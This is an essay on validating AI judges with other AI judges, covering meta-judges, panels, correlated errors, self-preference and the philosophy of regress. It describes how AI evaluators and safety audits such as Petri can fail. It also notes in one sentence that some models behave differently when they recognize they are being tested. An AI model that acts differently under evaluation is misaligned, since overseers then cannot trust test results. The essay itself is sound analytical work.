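# The regress of trust when AI systems evaluate AI systems

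## The problem of validating an AI evaluator with another AI evaluator

AI models now do much of the work of evaluating other AI models. They grade answers, compare systems, search for dangerous behavior, and produce scores used to train new models. These evaluators make mistakes, so anyone who relies on one needs a reason to think its mistakes are few, or at least of a known size. Often that reason is another AI model's verdict.

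Suppose a company has built a model that answers medical questions from the public. Before release, it collects 10,000 answers and wants to know how many are good enough. Doctors would need months to read them all, so the company uses an AI judge, an AI model that scores, ranks or passes the outputs of an AI system. The judge passes most of the answers. A manager asks how anyone knows that the judge grades well, so the engineers use a second AI model to check the judge's verdicts for errors. The second model finds few, and the manager asks why anyone should believe it.

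The company now has a chain of evaluation, in which each evaluator is trusted because another evaluation supports it. (An evaluator is anything that judges an output, including a person or a test suite.) The company is fictional, but the first link in its chain is routine. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) graded 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, all replies to health questions. Physicians had written 41,180 criteria for what good replies to those questions should and should not contain. The researchers had no clinical expertise and could not feasibly apply that many criteria by hand, so they used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to do the grading.

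### How an AI judge works

Most AI judges are general-purpose language models with special instructions. An engineer writes a prompt that contains the question, the answer under review and the grading rules, and asks for the verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. Some prompts include a few graded examples, and some ask the model to reason in writing before giving a score. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that 132 steered the judge through its prompt, while only 10 gave it extra training.

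The grading rules are usually a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. HealthBench, the OpenAI test set from which Agnoli and colleagues took their questions, has a separate rubric for every question. One criterion awards seven points to an answer that says antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another takes away eight points if the answer recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A program then adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the highest possible total.

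A score of this kind can depend on a single yes-or-no judgment. Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth +7 and +5 and a third that deducts 8 points for dangerous advice, so that a perfect answer earns 12 points. An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (7 − 8) / 12, or about −0.08. If the judge overlooks the dangerous advice, the same answer gets a respectable 7 / 12, or about 0.58.

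The other common arrangement is pairwise choice, in which the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. After many comparisons, a program can give each system a rating, often with the Elo method from chess, in which a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. These ratings rank the systems but don't show whether even the best one is safe to use with patients.

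*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) distinguishes judges that receive a reference answer from judges that do not. A judge with a reference checks whether the answer agrees with it, while a judge without one must supply the medical knowledge itself. The rubric sits somewhere between, since it puts part of a physician's knowledge into the prompt but leaves the model to decide whether the answer meets the criteria.

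How far an AI judge's verdict can be trusted depends partly on what its prompt includes. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, runs a benchmark in which models answer questions about long professional documents. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but neither the name of the model that wrote the answer nor the document itself. Leaving out the name guards against favoritism, but without the document the judge cannot detect when a criterion misstates what the document contains, and an error in the criterion can make the verdict wrong.

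### Why developers use AI judges, and how widely

The main reason to use an AI judge is the volume of answers to grade. At five minutes an answer, the company's 10,000 answers would take one physician about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, and the next version of the model would need the same again. Artificial Analysis' document benchmark has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, and every model attempts every task five times, so each model tested needs 6,375 verdicts. Cheaper automatic measures have existed for decades, but Li and colleagues point out that these compare wording, and an answer can share most of its words with a correct one and still be medically wrong. An AI judge can at least recognize a paraphrase. However, Chehbouni and colleagues list low cost and easy scaling among the assumptions about AI judges that researchers have not examined closely enough.

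The use of AI judges has still grown very fast. The review by Li and colleagues found 7 healthcare studies from 2024 that used them, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. AI judges are also common in general benchmarks now. Five of the nine evaluations in the late-2026 version of Artificial Analysis' main index use an AI judge for at least part of their scoring, and those five carry 60% of the index's weight. The company also runs HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, and a test on long medical records in which three AI judges vote.

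Safety testing also relies on AI judges. In Petri, a set of tools Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model simulates a scenario and converses with the model being tested, and a judge model then scores the transcript for behavior such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models tend to sabotage AI research. *Inspect Petri*, from the nonprofit Meridian Labs, supplies more than 170 ready-made starting instructions for such audits. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*) because it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral. A neutral owner helps with worries about motive, but changing owners does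 not affect whether the judge model reads transcripts correctly.

When a judge's score is used as a reward in training, the model writes answers, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Gunjal and colleagues did this with weighted rubric criteria in 2025, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026). If a judge scores confident-sounding answers too highly, using it only for grading gives the company a misleading report, while using it to supply the reward trains the model to sound confident.

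### The regress

In *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) call a model like the second one in the company's chain a meta-judge, or "judge of judges". It is given the question, the answer and the first judge's evaluation, and it confirms, corrects or criticizes that evaluation. In one design they survey, the meta-judge scores every judgment and a program discards those below a threshold. They see the approach as promising and argue for it by pointing out, fairly, that researchers rarely examine an AI judge's verdicts except by comparing them with human labels.

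But the meta-judge is itself a language model, so the manager's question applies to it too. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) asks "who or what monitors the judges?" and argues that endless chains of monitoring are unavoidable when nobody knows the correct verdicts and nobody is willing to take the evaluators on trust. Both conditions hold for the company. It has no answer key for the 10,000 medical replies, and the manager will not trust an evaluator without a reason.

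Sextus Empiricus recorded this pattern among the arguments of the ancient Greek skeptics, and tradition credits it to Agrippa, who probably lived in the first century CE. Anyone who must support a claim with a reason, and that reason with another, has three ways to proceed.

A third model can check the second, a fourth can check the third, and so on indefinitely. In practice, the series stops when money or patience runs out, which leaves the last model unchecked.

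Validating one AI evaluator with another can be circular. In the most obvious case, the engineers trust the second model because it agrees with the judge, and trust the judge because the second model approved it. The circularity is harder to spot when it involves other people's work. The engineers might choose the second model because it ranked first on a medical leaderboard, without noticing that the leaderboard's grader was the same model they are using as the judge. Silva and colleagues describe a training method in which one model takes turns as the author of the answer, the judge and the meta-judge. Whatever the method's merits for training, approval from such a meta-judge would be weak evidence about the judge, especially since AI models can share the same biases.

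The company can instead stop adding evaluators at some point, called the end point of the chain of evaluation. The engineers could pay physicians to grade a few hundred of the 10,000 answers and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. A sample of outputs that people have labeled for this purpose is called an anchor set. The engineers could also try the judge on checkable tasks, where a test, a known answer, a proof or a later event settles the result. A dose calculation with one right number is an example.

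Most practitioners stop the regress at some reference measure. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow, in which the judge's users choose the cases and criteria, adjust the judge, run it on everything, and report how closely its scores follow a reference they picked themselves. Agnoli and colleagues stopped at 3,000 physician-graded examples, on which they compared GPT-4.1 with the physicians. The ancient skeptics also objected to stopping, because a stopping point chosen without a reason is arbitrary, and giving a reason continues the regress. Some people reply that human judgment is the one end point that escapes this objection, a position that rests on its own premises.

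### An average, a ranking or a single verdict

How good the judge has to be depends on how the company plans to use its verdicts. People have at least three purposes in asking for validation, and evidence that serves one can be useless for another.

The company may want to know what share of the answers is acceptable. Suppose physicians, given the time, would pass 8,000 of the 10,000. The judge passes 300 answers that they would fail and fails 300 that they would pass. These 600 errors cancel out, so the judge's pass rate is the correct 80%, which is good enough for a report to the board.

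Suppose instead that the company wants to show a patient each answer as soon as the judge passes it. The company now needs each verdict to be correct, so it doesn't help that the judge's errors cancel out across many answers. Of the 8,000 answers the judge passes, 300 are bad, or about one in 27. A patient who receives a bad answer gains nothing from the good answer that the judge wrongly withheld from someone else.

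An AI judge can rank systems correctly despite large errors in its scores, as long as the errors are about the same for each system. Suppose a company must choose between an older version of its model, which deserves 80%, and a newer one, which deserves 82%. A lenient judge that adds five points to both reports 85% and 87%, so the company still chooses the better model. But when the systems are close, even small errors can reverse the ranking if they are uneven. If the judge is lenient mainly toward long answers, and the older version writes longer ones, the judge might add five points to the older version and one to the newer. The scores would then be 85% and 83%, and the company would keep the worse model.

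A judge that grades every item correctly also gives the right average and the right ranking, but a judge can get the average or the ranking right while misgrading individual items. Testers who know this limit what they report. *MeditronFO* (2026), on a method for building clinical language models, compares its own HealthBench grades for one model with the grades that OpenAI published for the same model. The gap between the two graders varied with the type of criterion, so no single correction could remove it. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only under one grader and does not set its scores beside published ones. This gives up the average to protect the ranking, but protects it only partly, because a grader that is harsh on one type of criterion will still be harder on models whose strengths lie there. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models behind its index in August,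 scores rose slightly and the order of the models stayed largely the same. The change therefore mattered little to readers who wanted only the order, but it affected anyone tracking a model's score from July to August.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, checks its grader separately on single verdicts, case scores, and rankings. Two physicians per case judged whether an answer met each criterion, which gives a standard for single verdicts. For the score of a whole case, the paper computes two kinds of error. The signed error is the grader's score minus the physicians', and the absolute error is the size of that difference regardless of direction. A grader that is ten points too high on one case and ten too low on the next has an average signed error of zero and an average absolute error of ten. For rankings, if the grader and one of the competing models come from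 the same developer, the paper also reports that model's rank under a second grader.

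## Whether the chain has to end in human judgment

Many people who work with AI judges believe that only a person can end the chain. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) gives a practical reason: AI judges often match human evaluations closely but sometimes don't, for unclear reasons, so nobody can know whether a particular judge is reliable without comparing it with human evaluations. That comparison brings back the cost of human evaluation, which the judge was supposed to remove.

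The belief rests on an argument that is easier to examine in steps:

1. An AI evaluator's verdict deserves belief only if someone knows that the evaluator is reliable on cases of that kind.
2. That knowledge has to come from an evaluation of the evaluator.
3. No AI evaluator can vouch for itself.
4. A chain of evaluation that never ends, or that loops back on itself, gives no support.
5. So if an AI verdict deserves belief, its chain of evaluation stops at something other than an AI evaluation.

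The words "of that kind" in premise 1 matter, because a judge that reliably catches wrong drug doses may be poor at grading psychiatric advice. A comparison from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, illustrates premise 3. It is useless to ask a man whether he is honest, since honest men and liars both say yes. Premise 4 comes from the ancient skeptics.

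Premise 1 covers only AI evaluators. If it covered everyone, the physicians would need to be evaluated too, and so would whoever evaluated them, and it would follow that no verdict deserves belief. Anyone who uses the argument must therefore give a reason for treating AI evaluators differently from people.

Nothing in the conclusion mentions people. To reach human judgment, the argument needs a further premise:

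6. Only human judgment can end a chain of AI evaluations.

### Events and proofs as rival end points

Suppose the medical company also has a model that predicts whether a patient's potassium will be too high at the next blood test, and an AI judge that rates each prediction as sound or unsound. A week later the laboratory measures the potassium. If the judge called 1,000 predictions sound and 300 of them turned out wrong, the company has learned something about the judge's accuracy without asking a physician. The company also needs a reason to trust the laboratory's instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes how technicians calibrate instruments against reference standards, which a chain of comparisons connects to a primary standard. That chain ends in a physical standard and the theory behind it.

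The chain might also end in formal proof instead of human judgment. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of a logic. It is not an AI model, and its result doesn't depend on whether any mathematician finds the proof convincing.

Defenders of premise 6 can reply that both cases involve people. Somebody decided that potassium was worth predicting and chose the level that counts as too high. Somebody also wrote down the theorem, and a proof checker will accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. William Alston (1986) argued in *Epistemic Circularity* that people also have to read the result. He imagined using a photograph to check a report of a goldfinch, a second instrument to read the photograph, and a third to record the second's output. However long the series, "someone must use his/her senses to determine the reading of some instrument."

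All of this is true, but it supports a much weaker claim than the defenders want. A clerk can read a potassium level off a laboratory report without any view on whether the prediction was sensible. Premise 6 is true if "human judgment" means any human contribution to an evaluation, but false if it means, as people usually understand it, that a person has to judge the outputs.

### Three human roles

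People do three separate things in an evaluation. They set the criterion when they decide what counts as success, as physicians did when they wrote HealthBench's grading criteria. They give verdicts when they read particular answers and say which are acceptable. They certify the instrument when they establish that it works, for example by running samples of known concentration through the laboratory's analyzer or inspecting a proof checker's code.

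The amount of human work differs greatly. To check 10,000 potassium predictions, a physician sets one threshold, a technician certifies one analyzer, and nobody judges the individual predictions. People can also set criteria in advance for 10,000 medical replies, but no later event will show whether most of the replies were good. Someone has to judge at least some of them, or find a better substitute than another AI model.

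A company can also include a human reviewer in name only. According to the University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, evaluators usually bring a person back into an AI evaluation because of circularity, often by showing them the AI judge's score and asking for corrections. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a bias called anchoring. A physician who sees "pass" before reading the reply is partly repeating the judge's verdict, so the evaluation is still partly circular.

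### Whether an evaluator needs validation first

Some philosophers reject premise 1. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows the process is reliable. A child who sees a tree knows it is there without having studied the accuracy of human vision. By the same reasoning, a manager could learn from a reliable AI judge that an answer is good before anyone had validated the judge.

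Alston argued that the demand for prior validation never ends. Suppose that seeing a tree is not enough to know it is there, and that one must also be justified in believing that sight is reliable. Seeing plus that justified belief is then the condition for knowledge. The same demand applies to this new condition, so one must also be justified in believing that beliefs formed under it are reliable, and so on at each level. At some point we have to accept that a condition can hold without a further belief about it, and Alston asked, "But if at some point, why not at the outset?"

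Alston went further and defended a kind of circular argument. Someone could collect many perceptual beliefs, check each by looking again, and conclude from the record that perception is reliable. The person has to rely on this conclusion in practice to accept the premises, even though it is not one of them. Alston called this epistemic circularity and argued that such an argument can still justify its conclusion.

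A counterexample from Jonathan Vogel, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this hard to accept. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she does not know it is reliable. She sees that it reads "full," concludes from this that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After many such checks, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Every step used a reliable process, yet she seems to have learned nothing about the gauge. The company could do the same by asking its judge whether each answer is good, accepting the verdict, and counting it as correct. After 10,000 answers the judge would have a perfect record, even if half its verdicts were wrong.

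The same encyclopedia entry describes Stewart Cohen's remedy, a principle that a source gives people knowledge only if they know it is reliable. But the principle rules out Roxanne's method only if she must know the source is reliable before she can learn anything from it, and that requirement brings back the regress. The entry finds no fully satisfactory solution.

The company can manage without one. Even Alston accepted that a circular argument cannot rationally persuade someone who doubts its conclusion. The manager does doubt it, with good reason, because AI judges make mistakes and some make many more than others. In a later book, Alston conceded that anyone can defend a crystal ball by arguing that if it is reliable, its own record will show it. Reliabilism gives a good reason to think premise 1 is too strict as a definition of knowledge, but the premise is still a sensible rule for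 someone who must choose between judges or defend the choice to a regulator.

### Thermometers and gravitational waves

Scientists have faced this problem with physical instruments. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, describes how it arose for temperature in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Testing that would mean plotting the volume of mercury against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer that is already trusted. A theory of heat could also show whether mercury expands evenly, but developing the theory requires trustworthy thermometers.

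According to Chang, people got out of the circle by starting with the imperfect bodily sense of hot and cold. They built thermoscopes, tubes of liquid without a numbered scale, and trusted them because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Later they used thermoscopes to correct their sensations. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in the same lukewarm bucket, the first hand feels cold and the second warm, but a thermoscope gives a single reading. Scientists decided to trust the instrument over the sense they had first used to validate it. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which investigators use a provisional standard to learn things that let them improve the standard.

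This is a serious challenge to premise 6, because human judgment could start the chain without being the final authority. A company might first trust an AI judge because its verdicts match those of physicians. Later, the company might find that the physicians grade the same answer differently on different days, while the judge grades consistently and its verdicts better predict which patients come to harm. The company would then have reason to side with the judge in some disagreements.

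But steadiness alone would not be enough. NYU lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature* reproduce a comparison of thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three read 0 at the freezing point and 100 at the boiling point, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26. AI judges could likewise agree with physicians about excellent and dangerous answers but differ widely on those in between.

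Thermometer makers could also test their standards by experiment. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and found that the purged water did not boil until 112.2°C. The supposedly fixed boiling point depended on dissolved air, which nobody had been controlling for. Later investigators learned which conditions kept the boiling point steady enough to use. An AI judge has nothing to correct it if its verdicts are never checked against results of that kind. Chang also sees the value of such mutually supporting systems in progress "rather than justification," as quoted in the NYU notes. The history of thermometry gives reason to expect that evaluation can improve over the years, but the manager can't use it to decide whether to believe this week's verdicts.

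The sociologist Harry Collins drew a more troubling lesson from the search for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber reported detecting them around 1970, but other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Either there was nothing to find or their detectors were poor. A good detector was one that gave the right result, but the right result was what physicists disputed. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2016) recalls making this point in 1975 and later naming it the experimenter's regress. In *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Perovic (2017) summarizes Collins's view that only an agreement from outside the experimental procedures breaks the circle. If Collins is right, events in the world cannot end a chain by themselves, since people must first agree on which instruments to believe.

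Allan Franklin replied that physicists have a reasonable method for this, calibration, in which they feed a detector a signal of known strength and see whether it registers. Collins, in a chapter summary published by Cardiff University, suggests that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept calibration with electrostatic pulses, which are not gravitational waves. That is a fair point about calibration, but according to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, the critics also questioned a claim of coincidences between two detectors whose data had been taken four hours apart. A method that finds simultaneous signals in recordings from different times is suspect under any theory of gravity. Physicists had reached a consensus against Weber's claim by 1975, and they had reasons for it beyond their agreement with each other.

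Franklin seems to have the better argument in this case, though Collins's worry also applies to AI judges. The company can calibrate its judge by planting a known error, such as a doubled dose of warfarin, in otherwise good answers. A judge that misses the planted error is faulty, but one that catches it may still miss the less obvious errors that a model makes on its own.

### Whether human judges are exempt

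Premise 1 requires AI evaluators to be validated but exempts people. Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* makes that exemption hard to defend. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Agreement and credentials depend on the opinions of more experts. Track records are more promising because novices can sometimes check them. Most people cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but they can see whether the eclipse happens. A chain that stops at a physician's verdict can therefore be extended to examiners, to colleagues and finally to what happened to patients.

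Human verdicts about text often lack even this backing. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in language generation, which found vague instructions, criteria that researchers defined inconsistently or not at all, and no shared practices. They also cite evidence that an AI judge's correlation with human raters can look better than it should when the raters are very uncertain.

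There are still good reasons to prefer a physician to an untested AI judge today. Physicians have training and a track record, and an employer or licensing board can hold them responsible for mistakes. An AI judge could also acquire a track record. Holding it responsible would be harder, but while responsibility gives people a reason to take care, it does not show that their verdicts are correct.

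### Evaluations of human reactions and values

People are part of what some evaluations measure. If the company wants to know whether patients understand its model's replies, it can't leave patients out of the evaluation. Relevance in web search also depends on people, since a page is relevant to someone who wants something. Dalton, Hasibi and colleagues (2025) warn that search systems are starting to use signals from AI models, while researchers use AI models to judge the results. A system could then score well because its criteria for relevance match the judge's, whether or not people find what they need.

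This is the best case for premise 6, but it requires people to react, which is different from judging. A patient who reads a reply and measures the right dose has supplied the evidence without grading anything. An AI judge could learn to predict such reactions, and the company could test those predictions on a sample of patients. The company would need new samples from time to time, because patients and their expectations change.

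A related argument concerns value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on acceptable values. Evaluating a model's values requires specifying what counts as misaligned conduct and testing whether the model engages in it. Developers can hand much of the testing to an AI evaluator because they can check its findings against the specification, but they have no such independent standard for checking the specification itself. To trust an AI evaluator to write the specification, people would need to know that the evaluator's own values were sound, which is the kind of question the specification was meant to help answer. On this view, delegating the whole evaluation cannot be safe.

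One argument that the chain need not end in human judgment is that people rarely verify everything they delegate. Scientists rely on results they never replicate, because others can challenge the procedures and hold the researchers to account. Similarly, people could write the main principles and let an AI evaluator refine them for unusual cases. This would be reasonable if developers could confirm that the evaluator handled those cases predictably and that people could find and correct its mistakes. But some models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, so predictable behavior in tests is weak evidence of predictable behavior elsewhere. Until that changes, there is a strong case for keeping people in charge of the evaluation criteria, though this does not require them to give every verdict.

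### How disagreement adds up along a chain

Whether a chain of judges ends in human judgment or something else, the judges further from that end have weaker support. Suppose a company has physicians grade 10,000 medical replies as pass or fail, and has judges A, B and C grade the same replies. It compares A with the physicians, B with A, and C with B, and finds that each pair disagrees on at most 5% of the replies, or 500. The company wants to use C because it is the cheapest.

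If C and the physicians disagree about a reply, then at least one neighboring pair in the chain must disagree about it too. The replies on which the two ends differ therefore cannot outnumber the disagreements along the three links combined:

500 + 500 + 500 = 1,500, or 15%.

This is an upper limit, which the chain reaches when each link's disagreements fall on different replies. If a reply changes from pass to fail at one link and back again at the next, the changes cancel. If each pair disagreed on exactly 5% of replies, independently of the other pairs, the ends would differ on about 13.6%. In general, if each of *n* links has at most 5% disagreement, the ends can differ on up to 5*n*% of replies, so a chain of 20 links doesn't guarantee any agreement between its ends.

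The limit also holds only if every pair graded the same set of replies. If the company compared A with the physicians on routine questions and B with A on difficult ones, it could not add the percentages.

Even with only 15% disagreement, C could miss most of the bad replies. If the physicians would fail 2,000 of the 10,000 replies, all 1,500 disagreements could be bad replies that C passes. C would then catch only 500 of the 2,000, although every neighboring pair agreed at least 95% of the time. The company can avoid this accumulation by comparing C directly with the physicians.

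## What agreement among AI evaluators shows

Disagreements can build up when engineers check each judge only against the one before it. Engineers can instead have all the judges grade the same replies and trust the verdicts on which they agree. This is still circular, since one AI model's verdict supports another's, but people often rely on agreement in this way. If three strangers separately describe the same car leaving an accident, the police have reason to believe them without knowing whether any of them is usually observant.

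### Panels, meta-judges and consistency tests

A panel is a group of models that grade the same item, usually by majority vote. The hope is that models from different families have different quirks, which the vote cancels out. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested a panel on 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Judges from five model families decided whether each answer had followed its instructions. The majority vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges. It also reduced but did not eliminate the judges' tendency to pass their own failed answers.

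A meta-judge can also take several judges' verdicts and either pick the best or write a new one based on all of them. Silva and colleagues report that discarding the verdicts that meta-judges scored low raised precision (the share of kept verdicts that are correct) by more than 15% on the JudgeBench test set. But the medical company would still need a way to grade the replies whose verdicts it discarded.

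A consistency test looks for contradictions in one judge's verdicts. A judge that prefers answer A to answer B should still prefer A when the prompt lists B first, and if it also prefers B to C, it should prefer A to C. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test built on these two requirements that uses no human labels. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares all 15 pairs of six answers, in both orders. SAGE reports the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. In the harder version, one model wrote all six answers, so they were close in quality. Even the best of the thirteen judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of these cases.

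### When agreement is evidence

Suppose the company's panel has three judges, each right about 90% of the replies. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake on a reply makes the others no more likely to be wrong about it. The majority is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972, or 97.2%.

Under the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, if judges choosing between two answers err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, adding enough judges brings the accuracy of their majority vote arbitrarily close to 100%.

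Now suppose that all three judges fail together on 5% of the replies, perhaps because they learned the same outdated advice about a drug. Each judge is still right 90% of the time overall, so out of every 100 replies it gets those 5 wrong and another 5 of the remaining 95. If these other errors are independent, the majority is right on about 99.2% of the remaining replies:

0.95 × 0.992 = 0.942, or 94.2%.

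A hundred more judges with the same outdated knowledge would correct nearly all the independent errors but none of the shared ones, so the majority could never be right more than 95% of the time.

The shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. On 10,000 replies, the independent judges would be unanimous on 7,300 and wrong on 10 of those. The judges with shared errors would be unanimous on roughly 8,580 and wrong on 500 of those.

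The company cannot tell from the votes alone which kind of panel it has. Three independent judges that were each right 95% of the time would also be unanimous about roughly 8,580 replies, and almost all of those verdicts would be correct. To distinguish the two panels, the company needs the right verdicts for at least a sample of replies, from a source other than the panel.

### How often models make the same mistakes

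Researchers who check models' answers against known correct answers find that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models.

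These shared errors distort grading. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and reject a correct answer that differs from its own. As a result, judges in a study by Kim and colleagues overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

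In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how shared errors affect a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people on each pair. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, or 5.1%, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation, the majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates was right about 94% of the time.

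People disagreed about many of those sentence pairs, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible readings. But the panel also scored lower than its best member (92.7% versus 95.5%) on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means uncorrelated and 1 means identical, then

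effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 judges. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1/*ρ*, about 2.6 here, unless the new judges make different mistakes. The formula describes how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict the majority's accuracy. For comparison, the three judges who fail together on 5% of replies have an error correlation of about 0.47.

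More capable models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The judges were right 92% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 98% expected if their errors had been independent. The errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

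Choosing judges from different companies did not help much, because frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three of Google's Gemini models did. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six frontier ones brought in different errors and raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, that mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each were alone.

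Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues ran one statistical test that counted every vote as separate evidence and another that counted each pair of answers once. In up to 28% of comparisons, only the test that counted every vote found a significant difference.

Panels tend to do better than their average member. A company with no labels cannot know which member is best, so it has reason to prefer a panel to a judge picked at random, but it still cannot determine from this how often the panel is wrong.

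### Self-preference and preference leakage

An AI judge shares more errors with itself than with any other model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that a model would not look biased merely because it wrote better answers. All eight models favored their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did.

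Part of this self-preference may be error rather than favoritism. A model that has learned something false will write it in an answer and then approve it as a judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from an equally capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style as a clue by asking judges to score selections instead of written text. Self-preference disappeared when judges were not told who had made each selection, but returned when the researchers labeled selections "self" or "other", even if the labels were false.

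The company's scores would be too high in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the author's name can prevent favoritism based on labels, but it can't help a judge notice a mistake that it would make itself. Pombal and colleagues found an example in computer code, where automatic tests determine whether a program works. GPT-5 judged about 97% of the test results correctly, but it was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models, plausibly because the misunderstanding that caused the bug also kept GPT-5 from noticing it.

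On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference moved models' scores by up to 10 points, enough to reorder the leading models. They had no verdicts known to be correct, so they used the majority vote of five AI judges as the reference. This method can reveal a judge that rates its own answers higher than the others do, but not an error that most of the five share.

A judge can also favor models that learned from it. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, and the larger model may later serve as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges clearly favored models trained on their answers and that the bias was hard to detect, especially on subjective questions. The medical company could choose a judge from another developer and still have this problem if a contractor had used that judge to write some of the training data.

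### Circular evaluation of search engines

Search engines demonstrate circularity clearly because researchers can compare AI and human labels for the same results. Normally, human assessors label which passages are relevant to a query, and a program scores each search engine from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant passages appear near the top. Umbrela is an AI judge that replaces the human assessors. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) scored 60 leading entries from a 2024 search competition with both kinds of label. The two sets of scores ranked only about 8% of pairs of entries differently.

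The researchers then used Umbrela to reorder each system's results, as a developer might reasonably do. The results did improve when scored with human labels. But Umbrela was now grading rankings it had helped produce, and it disagreed with people on 18% of the pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones.

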